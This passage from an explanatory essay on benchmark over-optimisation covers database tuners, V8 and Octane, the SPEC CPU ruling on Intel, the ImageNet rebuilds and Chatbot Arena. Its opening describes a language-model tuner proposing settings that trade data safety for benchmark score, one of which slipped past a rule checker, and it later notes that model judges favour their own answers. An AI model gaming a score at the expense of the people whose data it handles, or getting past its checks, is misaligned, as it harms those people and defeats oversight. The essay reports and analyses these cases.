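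AgenticDB's score was throughput divided by latency, so doubling throughput and halving latency counts as a fourfold gain. It scored more than four times as high as the best competing tuner on a write-only MySQL workload, but 8.5 per cent higher on a read-only workload. Relaxed flushing could produce that pattern. But AgenticDB also more than doubled the best competing score on a read-only PostgreSQL workload, where flushing hardly matters, so it clearly found large gains elsewhere. Yang and colleagues do not say whether it relaxed flushing in the write tests, so a reader can't tell how much of the lead an organisation could use without risking its data.

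The fixed rules did catch one related proposal. The language model suggested weakening the separation between transactions that run at the same time, and the checker rejected the change because it would have altered what the benchmark was testing.

Another risky proposal from the model got past the checker. It would have limited PostgreSQL to a minimal log, which is enough for recovering from a crash but not for maintaining a standby copy on another server. PostgreSQL failed to start because the settings for sending the log to other servers were still on, and AgenticDB then restored the old value. If the model had also turned those settings off, the database could have started normally and perhaps run faster, but without the ability to keep a standby.

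### Harms that nobody listed

A list of forbidden settings takes little effort to write and works with any tuning algorithm. It suits fsync well because PostgreSQL's developers had documented the danger long before anyone automated the tuning. However, it does not protect against harms that its writers did not foresee.

Such harms are likely to arise in maintenance. When an application updates a record, PostgreSQL leaves the old version in its files, and a clean-up task called vacuuming later reclaims the space. In the 2017 experiments, the team vacuumed the database between tests, so a configuration that postponed vacuuming would have shown no drawback, much as the RNA could lose its replicase gene because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. At Société Générale, a daily job that collects statistics for planning queries slowed Oracle down every evening, so the team disabled it. That was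 reasonable in their tests, because they restored the database to its original state each time. A tuner that made the same change on a live system would gain speed in the evening but leave the query planner with increasingly outdated statistics. Ridgway's production managers similarly neglected repairs to set monthly records.

Some settings are harmless separately but harmful in combination, so rules about individual settings would not catch the problem. Lin and colleagues point out that PostgreSQL's documentation covers the memory allowance for queries and the maximum number of connections separately, although together they can exhaust the machine's memory. Suppose a tuner allows 256 megabytes per query on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. A test with 16 clients, each running one query that uses its full allowance, needs 4 gigabytes and passes. With 100 clients, the same configuration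 could need 25 gigabytes.

The list of forbidden settings also needs constant upkeep, because the tuner can change any new setting until somebody adds it. Over 15 years, the number of settings grew threefold in PostgreSQL and nearly sixfold in MySQL.

The opposite default would be to let the tuner change only settings that someone has reviewed. Yang and colleagues would object that limiting the settings gives up performance, and they attribute AgenticDB's lead partly to letting it tune so many. But Lin and colleagues varied 116 PostgreSQL settings one at a time and found that only 15 changed throughput by more than 5 per cent. At Société Générale, the best results came from tuning ten settings that an administrator had picked. An administrator can realistically check ten or fifteen settings for side effects, including how they interact, before a tuner changes them.

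## Browser engines and compilers tuned to benchmark scores

People who build web browsers and compilers also use benchmarks to decide which changes to keep. Unlike the database tuners, they mostly work by hand over years and understand what each change does, but they have still over-optimised. Google's engineers wanted to make real web pages faster, but found that some changes that raised their benchmark score made those pages slower.

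Most web pages contain programs written in JavaScript, and every browser has an engine that runs them. Google Chrome's engine is called V8. When a page loads, the engine parses the JavaScript (works out the structure of the text), compiles it into instructions for the processor, and runs it. If a function runs often, the engine spends extra time compiling a faster version. It also has a garbage collector, which frees memory that the program no longer needs. The share of time spent on each job varies a lot from one program to another.

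### SunSpider and the phone makers

Apple's SunSpider was the first influential JavaScript benchmark. In *The truth about traditional JavaScript benchmarks*, Meurer (2016), writing from inside the V8 team, credits SunSpider and its successors with most of the progress that engines had made, including reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. Once the engines were fast, however, engineers could gain more by exploiting quirks of the tests.

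One SunSpider test repeats an operation 600,000 times, although the result is zero after the first pass and stays zero. An engine that detects this can skip the rest. V8 also timed its garbage collection to suit the benchmark. The whole benchmark took about 200 milliseconds, and one major collection could take 30. Each test ran in a new frame (a page inside a page), so V8 detected frames opening and closing in quick succession and collected garbage between them, when no test was running. These forced collections could badly slow an ordinary application that happened to open and close frames in the same way.

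The V8 team sometimes accepted lower benchmark scores to make real programs faster. V8 used to cache recently calculated sines and cosines, which helped with a SunSpider test that used the same three angles 204 times each. Real programs rarely repeat angles like that, and checking the cache slowed them down. The team removed the cache in 2013 and 2014, and the SunSpider score fell sharply.

Phone makers had less reason to be careful, because technology reviewers compared phones by their SunSpider scores. According to Meurer, some makers shipped old versions of V8 that scored higher than the current one. These versions had security holes that Google had fixed long before, and lacked the newer versions' improvements on real pages. Security was secondary, as data safety was for the database tuners.

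### Octane's early success

Google released its own suite, Octane, in August 2012. In *Octane*, Cazzulani (2012) promised that a high score on the new tests "directly translates to better and smoother performance in similar web applications". Five of the tests came from full-size programs, such as a PDF reader and a physics engine for games. The final version had 15 programs, two of which also measured pauses, so it produced 17 scores.

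Within days, Mozilla's *No Single Benchmark for the Web* questioned how well these scores would predict performance on other code. Two of the new tests were JavaScript versions of Bullet and Box2D, physics engines originally written in C++. A tool called Emscripten had produced other JavaScript versions of both, and the article reported timings for Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox on each.

| Physics engine | Octane's version | Emscripten version |
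|---|---|---|
| Bullet | Chrome 1.5 times faster | Chrome 1.5 times slower |
| Box2D | Chrome 1.6 times faster | Chrome 3 times slower |

The author worked on Emscripten and so had a stake in the comparison, but did not accuse Google of choosing flattering tests. The author thought it more likely that Google had picked these programs to optimise and Chrome had become fast at them. Even so, a high score on one version of a physics engine was a poor guide to speed on another version.

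Octane did a lot of good at first. V8's *Retiring Octane* credits it with pushing engines to run heavy computations fast enough for JavaScript to become a realistic alternative to C++ or Java, and with shortening garbage collection pauses. By 2015, most engines had the optimisations needed for a high score. Further gains in the score brought diminishing improvements on real pages, and some changes did damage.

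### How higher scores slowed real programs

One of these changes is aggressive inlining. Inlining means copying a function's code into the place that calls it, which saves the time needed to make the call but leaves more code to compile and keep in memory. Octane's tests run the same code over and over, so the time saved makes up for the extra compile time. Much of the code on a web page runs only briefly, so inlining may not save enough time to make up for the extra compiling.

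Suppose a page spends 30 per cent of its loading time running JavaScript and 40 per cent compiling it. An engineer changes the compiler to do more inlining, and the code then takes 10 per cent less time to run but 10 per cent more to compile. The page saves 3 per cent of its loading time and loses 4, so it loads 1 per cent more slowly. A benchmark that spends 65 per cent of its time running code and 5 per cent compiling it would save 6.5 per cent and lose 0.5, so the engineer would see a clear improvement in the score.

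A change to where V8 stored objects in memory harmed Ember, a popular framework for building web applications. V8 puts new objects in new space, which it cleans often because most objects are soon unneeded. It copies the objects that survive to old space, which it cleans less often and more slowly. One Octane program builds huge data structures in which most objects survive, so V8 spent much of its time copying them. The team made V8 track how many of the objects created at each place in a program survived. If enough did, V8 put later objects from that place straight into old space. This technique, called pretenuring, raised the program's score for pauses by over 250 per cent.

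Frameworks like Ember often create objects through a shared function called a factory. When an application starts, the factory makes objects that will last as long as the page is open, so V8 began putting all the factory's objects in old space. The application then used the same factory for temporary objects, which filled old space and forced the slow cleanings. Meurer recalls angry complaints from Ember's developers and users. The V8 team had good reasons to think pretenuring would help real applications, and still describes it as potentially useful. The trouble came from the rules for when to apply it, which the team had fitted to Octane.

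The team also optimised JavaScript's instanceof operator, which checks whether an object is of a given type, for a narrow set of cases found in Octane. This made server applications running on Node.js, which uses V8 outside the browser, significantly slower.

The Box2DWeb test, Octane's version of Box2D, contained a bug that V8 could exploit. The program compares two objects with the operators "<" and ">=". JavaScript compares objects like these by first converting each to text, and both become "[object Object]". The first comparison is therefore always false and the second always true, but V8 was doing the conversions every time. Meurer, who found the bug, changed V8 to check the objects' types and then fill in the known answers. The Box2DWeb score rose 15 per cent, from 48,063 to 55,359. Octane's total combines 17 scores, so it would rise by only about 1 per cent.

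Meurer expected to find the same mistake in plenty of real code, but later admitted that this was wrong and that the change was "purely a benchmark thing". The change did no direct harm to pages, but the V8 team notes that it complicated more general work on comparisons.

Octane could also penalise an optimisation that helps real pages. Many pages include functions that nobody ever calls, so engines save time by skimming each function at first and parsing it fully only when the program calls it. Engineers on other engines noticed that this seemed to lower Octane scores. One Octane program begins with an enormous function that it calls immediately, so skimming it first wastes time. The V8 team added a rule that skipped the skimming in this case, and the program's score for pauses nearly tripled. Meurer was fairly confident that the rule would not hurt real pages, but could not rule out harm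 from large functions that a page doesn't call straight away.

None of these accounts includes a figure for how much slower Ember or Node.js applications became. They are still good evidence that the harm occurred, because the engineers were describing their own mistakes and had little reason to invent them.

Timings from a test in Kraken, Mozilla's benchmark, show this kind of fragility. The test repeatedly divides by 2,048 and keeps the remainder. Remainders are much quicker to calculate when the divisor is a power of two, so V8 recorded the divisor and produced fast code for that value alone. When Meurer added an object that used 1,024 instead and played no part in the rest of the program, the running time rose from 64 to 81 milliseconds. V8's newer compiler checks each time whether the divisor is a power of two, and it took 69 milliseconds with or without the added object. The more robust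 method takes 8 per cent longer on the original test, so switching V8 back to the fragile method would register as an improvement on Kraken.

### Timing real pages

In 2016, the V8 team began measuring how real pages load. It recorded about 25 sites, including Facebook, Wikipedia and Google Maps, so it could replay the same page load before and after each change. It also built a tool that showed how much time each part of the engine took.

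The Octane benchmark spent over 70 per cent of its time running JavaScript and collecting garbage. According to Meurer, real web pages always spent less than 30 per cent of their time running JavaScript and never more than 5 per cent collecting garbage. They spent much of the rest parsing and compiling, which Octane barely tested. A faster parser would therefore have done little for the Octane score, even if it helped visitors a lot.

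The V8 team changed its priorities and reports that page loads became 10 to 20 per cent faster on average over the following year. It had already been working on its parser and on features that pages commonly use, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway. The 25 recorded sites are also a proxy, and engineers could over-optimise for them if they tuned V8 to the recordings for long enough. The team reduced this risk by choosing sites from different regions and built with different frameworks. In 2017 it stopped recommending Octane.

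### Speedometer

The V8 team and many reviewers turned to Speedometer, a benchmark that simulates a person using web applications. Its early versions added, completed and deleted items in to-do list apps written in several popular frameworks. When the V8 team profiled Speedometer, the split of time between parsing, compiling and running closely resembled that of the 25 sites.

Developers at WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, created the Speedometer benchmark in 2014 and at first controlled it alone. For version 3.0, released in March 2024, the teams behind the Chrome, Firefox and Safari engines agreed to govern it jointly. WebKit's *Speedometer 3.0* argues that joint governance makes the measurements and the choice of tests fairer. Mozilla's *Improving Performance in Firefox and Across the Web with Speedometer 3* (2024) says the teams share the goal of reflecting the real web as closely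 as possible. The tests now include charts, text editors and news sites as well as to-do lists. According to *Announcing Speedometer 3.1* (2025), by contributors from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, that release mainly made the timing more accurate.

Joint control makes it harder for one company to choose tests that suit its own browser. Octane had raised suspicions of this. But all three teams can still over-optimise for the same tests, and they have a strong incentive to do so, since Mozilla calls Speedometer 3 the best tool yet for improving browser performance.

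It is unclear whether Speedometer has drifted as Octane did. In the V8 team's results from 2016, the same changes that made pages load 10 to 20 per cent faster raised the Speedometer score by 20 to 30 per cent. Both improved, but anyone who judged the year's work by the score would have overestimated the benefit to visitors. A gap of that size is harmless if the two keep rising together. Checking whether they still do would require repeating the comparison with current browsers and sites.

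Benchmark designers can also discourage narrow tuning by choosing tests that conflict. JetStream's *In Depth* explains that the benchmark mixes tests from SunSpider, Octane and elsewhere, and that specialised tuning for one test might slow another. Conflicting tests can still all be unlike real pages, however, and the V8 team lists JetStream among the benchmarks with problems like Octane's.

### Web pages that recognise the testing tool

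Website owners can game speed scores as well. Rosenthal (2024), an engineer who works on Chrome's speed metrics, describes self-styled experts who sell a perfect score on Lighthouse, a Google testing tool that rates pages from 0 to 100. Their software detects Lighthouse and sends it a stripped page with far fewer scripts and sometimes different pictures. Human visitors still get the slow page, and the owner loses the tool's advice on how to fix it. Other developers exploit a metric that times how soon the screen changes after a click. Their pages hand control back to the browser before doing the work the visitor asked for. This delays the actual response, and although it may improve the measured time, it may not do so on a very busy page. Rosenthal does not conclude that such metrics are useless, and credits a benchmark for JavaScript frameworks with catching several changes that would have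 slowed browsers down.

### The SPEC CPU suites

Companies that buy servers often compare them using benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988 whose members include hardware and software makers. Its SPEC CPU suites test how fast a system does heavy computation. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, and the tester, usually a company that sells servers, compiles and runs them. The results therefore depend on the compiler as well as the processor, and processor makers such as Intel write their own compilers.

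Each program gets a score that compares its running time with that of a reference machine. The overall score for a suite is the geometric mean of the program scores. With ten programs, this is the tenth root of their product, so a compiler that doubles one of the ten scores raises the overall score by 7 per cent.

SPEC limits how testers can tune. For the "base" score, they must compile all the programs in a suite with a common set of options, while for the optional "peak" score they may choose options for each program. SPEC's rules for the 2017 suites (SPEC, 2020) also require any optimisation to improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suites. SPEC acknowledges that a legitimate optimisation that happens to help a benchmark is sometimes hard to distinguish from one that only targets it. SPEC assumes that testers are honest and has other members review results before it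 publishes them, but it has no independent auditors.

Compiler writers had made one SPEC test much less useful by the early 1990s. The first suite, from 1989, included matrix300, a program that multiplied large matrices (grids of numbers) and spent nearly all its time in one small piece of code. New compilers reordered the work so that the processor reused numbers while they were still in its fastest memory, and scores on this program rose several-fold. This was a legitimate optimisation that also helps other programs that multiply matrices. But the higher matrix300 scores inflated the overall SPEC score and told buyers with other kinds of software little about the performance they would get. SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suite.

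### The Intel ruling

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to many results for Intel processors. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first reported the warnings, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number at more than 2,600. The testers had used versions of Intel's compiler from 2022 and early 2023.

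In a note attached to one of the results, SPEC (2023) ruled that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, through a transformation with narrow applicability. SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r* describes the program as a tool for converting XML documents into web pages or text. The note does not explain the transformation. SPEC kept the old results online for historical reference but refused to publish new ones that used it.

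Knowing the dataset matters because the same program can behave very differently on other documents. The University of Alberta's *The Alberta Workloads for the SPEC CPU2017 Benchmark Suite* describes five additional inputs for the program and reports that execution varied greatly among them. Even a customer who ran this program might therefore have gained little from a compiler tuned to SPEC's documents.

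Tom's Hardware repeats a figure from the news site Phoronix that the transformation raised overall scores by 9 per cent. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* suggests a single-digit percentage, based on a comparison of two servers whose processors had nearly identical cores. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower on the XML converter.

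Two results from the server maker xFusion show the same pattern. In March 2023, the company tested an older Intel processor with the compiler that SPEC later objected to. In April 2024, after the ruling, it tested a newer Intel processor. Both runs used 64 copies of each program. SPEC (2024) lists the April 2024 scores.

| Program | 2023 score | 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl interpreter | 190 | 208 | +9% |
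| C compiler | 227 | 257 | +13% |
| Route planner | 473 | 488 | +3% |
| Network simulator | 182 | 220 | +21% |
| XML converter | 449 | 394 | −12% |

The first four programs improved by about 12 per cent on average. If the XML converter had improved as much, it would have scored about 500 on the newer machine, 27 per cent above its actual score of 394. An extra 27 per cent on one program out of ten raises the overall score by about 2.4 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the processors and compilers differed in other ways. An overall gain of 9 per cent would require the converter's score to more than double (1.09 to the tenth power is 2.4). The transformation may have worked that well on other machines, but its effect appears smaller in these two results.

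Even 2 per cent could matter to a buyer choosing between similar servers. ServeTheHome noticed that Intel had already removed the optimisation from the compiler for its next generation of processors by the time of the ruling, so most of the affected results had been public for a year or more before anyone warned buyers.

### New suites and a stricter rule

SPEC released the SPEC CPU 2026 suites on 5 May 2026 (SPEC, 2026). It retired the 2017 suites on 17 November. Companies can still self-publish results from the old suites, but they must disclose that SPEC has retired those suites.

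The number of benchmarks rose from 43 to 52, and the amount of source code more than doubled. The XML converter is gone, and the new programs include a Python interpreter, a chess engine and a translation system. The suite that xFusion ran had ten programs and its successor has 14, so doubling the score of one program now raises the overall score by 5 per cent instead of 7. Compiler writers also have more code to study to tune for all of it. These changes make narrow tuning less worthwhile, but the gain from a single program is still large enough to be tempting.

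SPEC also rewrote the rule on optimisations. The SPEC rules for 2026 ban "benchmark specials", meaning optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they do not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. An optimisation counts as a special if someone shows that it

- recognises a SPEC program by its name, location or similar details,
- relies on pieces of the program or its data stored inside the compiler, or
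- depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program before compilation.

The Intel transformation, as SPEC described it, seems to fall under the last of these. A compiler maker can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one piece of independent, real-world code by more than 1.75 per cent, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimisation on and off. If both sides prove their case, or neither does, SPEC considers softer evidence, such as whether an open-source compiler has adopted the same method. Nobody may alter the real-world code to resemble a SPEC program, and SPEC must be able to inspect it.

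The new rule is easier to enforce than the 2017 one, which required a credible claim that some real applications might benefit. The standard is still quite low, since an optimisation that doubled the score of a SPEC program and improved one other program by 2 per cent would pass. SPEC still relies on honest testers and peer review. Its CPU committee includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia, which, as competitors, have a reason to look for each other's tricks.

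The commercial incentive hasn't changed. In the same month that SPEC released the new suites, Intel ran them on one of its processors with both its own compiler and the free compiler GCC. Intel (2026) used the tests in marketing material to tell customers that the choice of compiler is among the decisions that most affect performance.

### Honest drift and targeted tuning

The V8 engineers mostly believed that Octane represented the web, and they tuned their engine beyond the point where that was true. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an extremal failure. Using advance knowledge of a test's code and data to tune a compiler looks more like an adversarial failure, though SPEC made no finding in its note about what Intel's engineers intended. They may have thought the method would help other programs, as Meurer thought when he exploited the Box2DWeb bug.

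Octane tuning was the more innocent case, but it did more harm to users because it slowed down applications they relied on. The Intel transformation misled people comparing servers, but neither SPEC nor the news reports suggest that it made any customer's software slower.

SPEC's new rule would probably have caught the Box2DWeb change, which had no effect on real code. It would probably have allowed pretenuring, because it only requires a compiler maker to find one real program that benefits, not to check whether others get slower. The V8 team could find such slowdowns by replaying real pages. SPEC can't easily do the same, because its users run thousands of different programs, many of them confidential. SPEC advises buyers to test their own applications if they can, and offers its benchmarks as a reference point for those who can't.

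Retiring a benchmark counters both honest and deliberate over-optimisation because engineers have to start again on unfamiliar programs. But benchmarks tend to be retired late. The V8 team retired Octane about two years after engines had made most of the gains they could on it, and SPEC kept the 2017 suites for almost three years after the Intel ruling. Buyers also lose a common scale. SPEC offers no formula for converting 2017 scores into 2026 scores, so someone with a five-year-old server may have to run the new programs on it to learn how much faster a replacement would be.

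A retired benchmark can still be useful as a guardrail metric, because a sudden fall in its score often means that somebody has broken something. But when the V8 team added many new JavaScript features in the mid-2010s, it had to work hard to keep scores on the old benchmarks from falling far, even though those benchmarks no longer resembled the pages people were visiting.

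## Machine-learning leaderboards: how far scores outrun ability

For about ten years, researchers competed to raise their scores on the same two image-recognition tests. This seems to have done much less damage than the V8 team did by tuning to Octane. In 2019, another group rebuilt both tests with new pictures. Every program scored lower on the new pictures, but the programs that had done best on the old ones generally still did best.

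Machine-learning models are programs that learn from examples. To build one that labels pictures, researchers split a collection of labelled pictures into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy (the share of pictures it labels correctly). Accuracy on the test set is a proxy for the goal, which is accuracy on pictures that nobody has collected yet. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a shared test.

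### Why a reused test should wear out

A test score is a fair estimate of a model's ability only if the test pictures played no part in building the model. In practice, researchers try a design, check its test score, keep it if the score went up, and then try another change. Some changes raise the score only because they happen to suit those pictures. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and it should get worse the longer people use a test.

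Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The luckiest set will score about 51.6 per cent. The contestant can do much better by using all 1,000 scores to combine the sets. They reverse every answer in each set that scored below half, so that almost every set is slightly better than chance, and then take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers score about 60 per cent on this test, but would still score only 50 per cent on new questions.

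*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that if researchers fix their list of models before seeing any scores, the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The same test can then be used for a very long list. That guarantee no longer holds once researchers use earlier scores to choose each model.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt

ImageNet tests models on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. CIFAR-10 uses tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check them under the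 original instructions. They tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
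| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy on new test images fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The newest models tended to lose less, which suggests that years of tuning to the test did not cause the drop, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. On CIFAR-10, models that scored 90 per cent on the old images scored about 79 per cent on the new ones, while models that scored 95 per cent on the old images scored about 88 per cent.

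Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They recorded what share of the workers agreed that each picture belonged in its category, and built three versions of the new ImageNet test with different levels of agreement. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test in the version with the highest agreement, which averaged 93 per cent, and 12 points lower in the version that averaged 73 per cent. All the pictures were correctly labelled, so a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include moved accuracy by 14 points. Agreement can't be the full explanation, though, because the original pictures averaged 71 per cent and were still easier than the 73 per cent version. The experiment also can't rule out overfitting that affected every model about equally.

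### Kaggle competitions

Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle avoid the problem of harder pictures because the site usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for both without knowing which is which, and they see only their public scores until the deadline. The private scores decide the winner. A model that has overfitted should therefore do better on the public part than on the private part.

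*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also from 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, even in a competition with over 35,000 submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps between the two scores. One had a split that wasn't properly random. The other four had test sets that were very small or effectively so; in one, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people.

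Some overfitting did occur. Large gaps were more common among the best submissions than expected by chance, but they were typically less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Kaggle's contestants also knew that a hidden test would decide the result, so they had a reason to avoid overfitting that people competing for a published score may lack.

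### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Kaggle study, discusses these results in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the essay, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because the scores don't carry over to other data. Researchers tested whether rankings do by building ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained on ImageNot from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

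Part of the explanation is that finding the best model is statistically easier than estimating every model's accuracy. Avrim Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard method, the Ladder, that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Under this method, the contestant who submitted 1,000 sets of random answers would learn almost nothing from most of them, and the majority-vote trick would fail. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers informally do something similar when they build only on clear improvements.

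Rankings also survive if a new test is harder for all models alike. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Accuracy is then

Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Take two classifiers with skills of 1.0 and 1.3, and let *σ* be 1. With a mean difficulty of 0, they score 76 and 82 per cent. With a mean difficulty of 0.5, they score 64 and 71 per cent. Both scores drop by more than 10 points, but the order is the same and the gap is slightly wider, much as on the rebuilt ImageNet. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

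Image classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), this lets researchers reuse a test for longer. When two classifiers make similar mistakes, a test set that happens to be hard lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them. Suppose two equally good classifiers take a test with 10,000 pictures. If one is right and the other wrong on 38 per cent of the pictures, the typical chance difference between their scores is about 0.6 percentage points. If they differ in this way on only 10 per cent, the typical difference is about 0.3 points.

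### What changed with language models

Hardt is less optimistic about today's tests of language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes him as believing benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

In the ImageNet era, competitors mostly trained their models on the same pictures. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions or similar ones. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes an early example in which several models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, scored up to 10 per cent higher on a well-known set of school mathematics problems than on a new set of similar ones.

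Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice material just before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Different benchmarks, even those meant to measure similar skills, gave contradictory rankings without the practice but agreed much better after it. The method requires training each model, and outsiders often don't have the access to do that.

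Many language-model benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks, and Hardt notes that adding weak models can then change the order of the top models. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models are added. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

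As models become more capable than the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, and these give higher scores to their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but Hardt reports that when the new models are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

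Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. Visitors can ask anything, which should make the test harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could privately enter many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

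*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports entering the same Cohere model twice under different names to test how much luck affects scores. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of many noisy scores is selecting for noise.

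The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. If a company enters 27 variants that all have a true score of 1,200, the largest of the 27 random errors will average about 2 standard deviations above zero. The top-scoring variant will therefore score about 1,220 on average.

LMArena argues that this advantage fades as new votes come in. If each variant had 1,000 votes when the company chose the winner, and the winner then collects 2,000 more, the lucky early votes make up only a third of its total and the advantage drops to about 7 points.

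| Equal variants tested | Average gain from luck | After twice as many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 7 points |

LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also points out that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. For equally good variants, LMArena's estimate is probably more accurate. On a chess-style rating scale like Arena's, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 per cent of votes. This is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

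Fresh votes do not remove the gain if the variants really differ in how much they appeal to voters. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" to help companies find the variant people prefer. This is true if voters' choices reflect what users need. But when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

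Companies can also train on the requests that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30 per cent. Visitors also repeated 7.3 per cent of the December 2024 requests word for word in January.

The team then trained three copies of a small model, varying only how much of the training material came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 requests taken from Arena. The copy trained with no Arena material won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, the copy with 30 per cent won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. Training on Arena material improved results on Arena-style requests but not on exam questions,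 though few people would expect practice at conversation to improve exam results. LMArena objects that another language model judged the 500 answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in real Arena votes.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can enter variants if there is capacity. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the company's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, and publication of every score.

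### What protected the older tests

Hidden attempts can't fully explain the difference between ImageNet and Arena, because ImageNet researchers also left many failed designs unpublished. But the original ImageNet test had 50,000 pictures, so luck had very little effect on scores. At 75 per cent accuracy, the best of 27 equally accurate models would gain about 0.4 percentage points from luck, while 26 points separated AlexNet from the best model that Recht and colleagues tested. On Arena, the gain from luck can be as large as the gap between neighbouring models.

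Hidden attempts are also harder to count now. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) finds that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to company announcements, which highlight selected benchmarks. A company can therefore choose the tests that give the best scores, as well as the best-scoring variant of its model. On Kaggle, by contrast, the organisers choose the test and the scoring before anyone enters.

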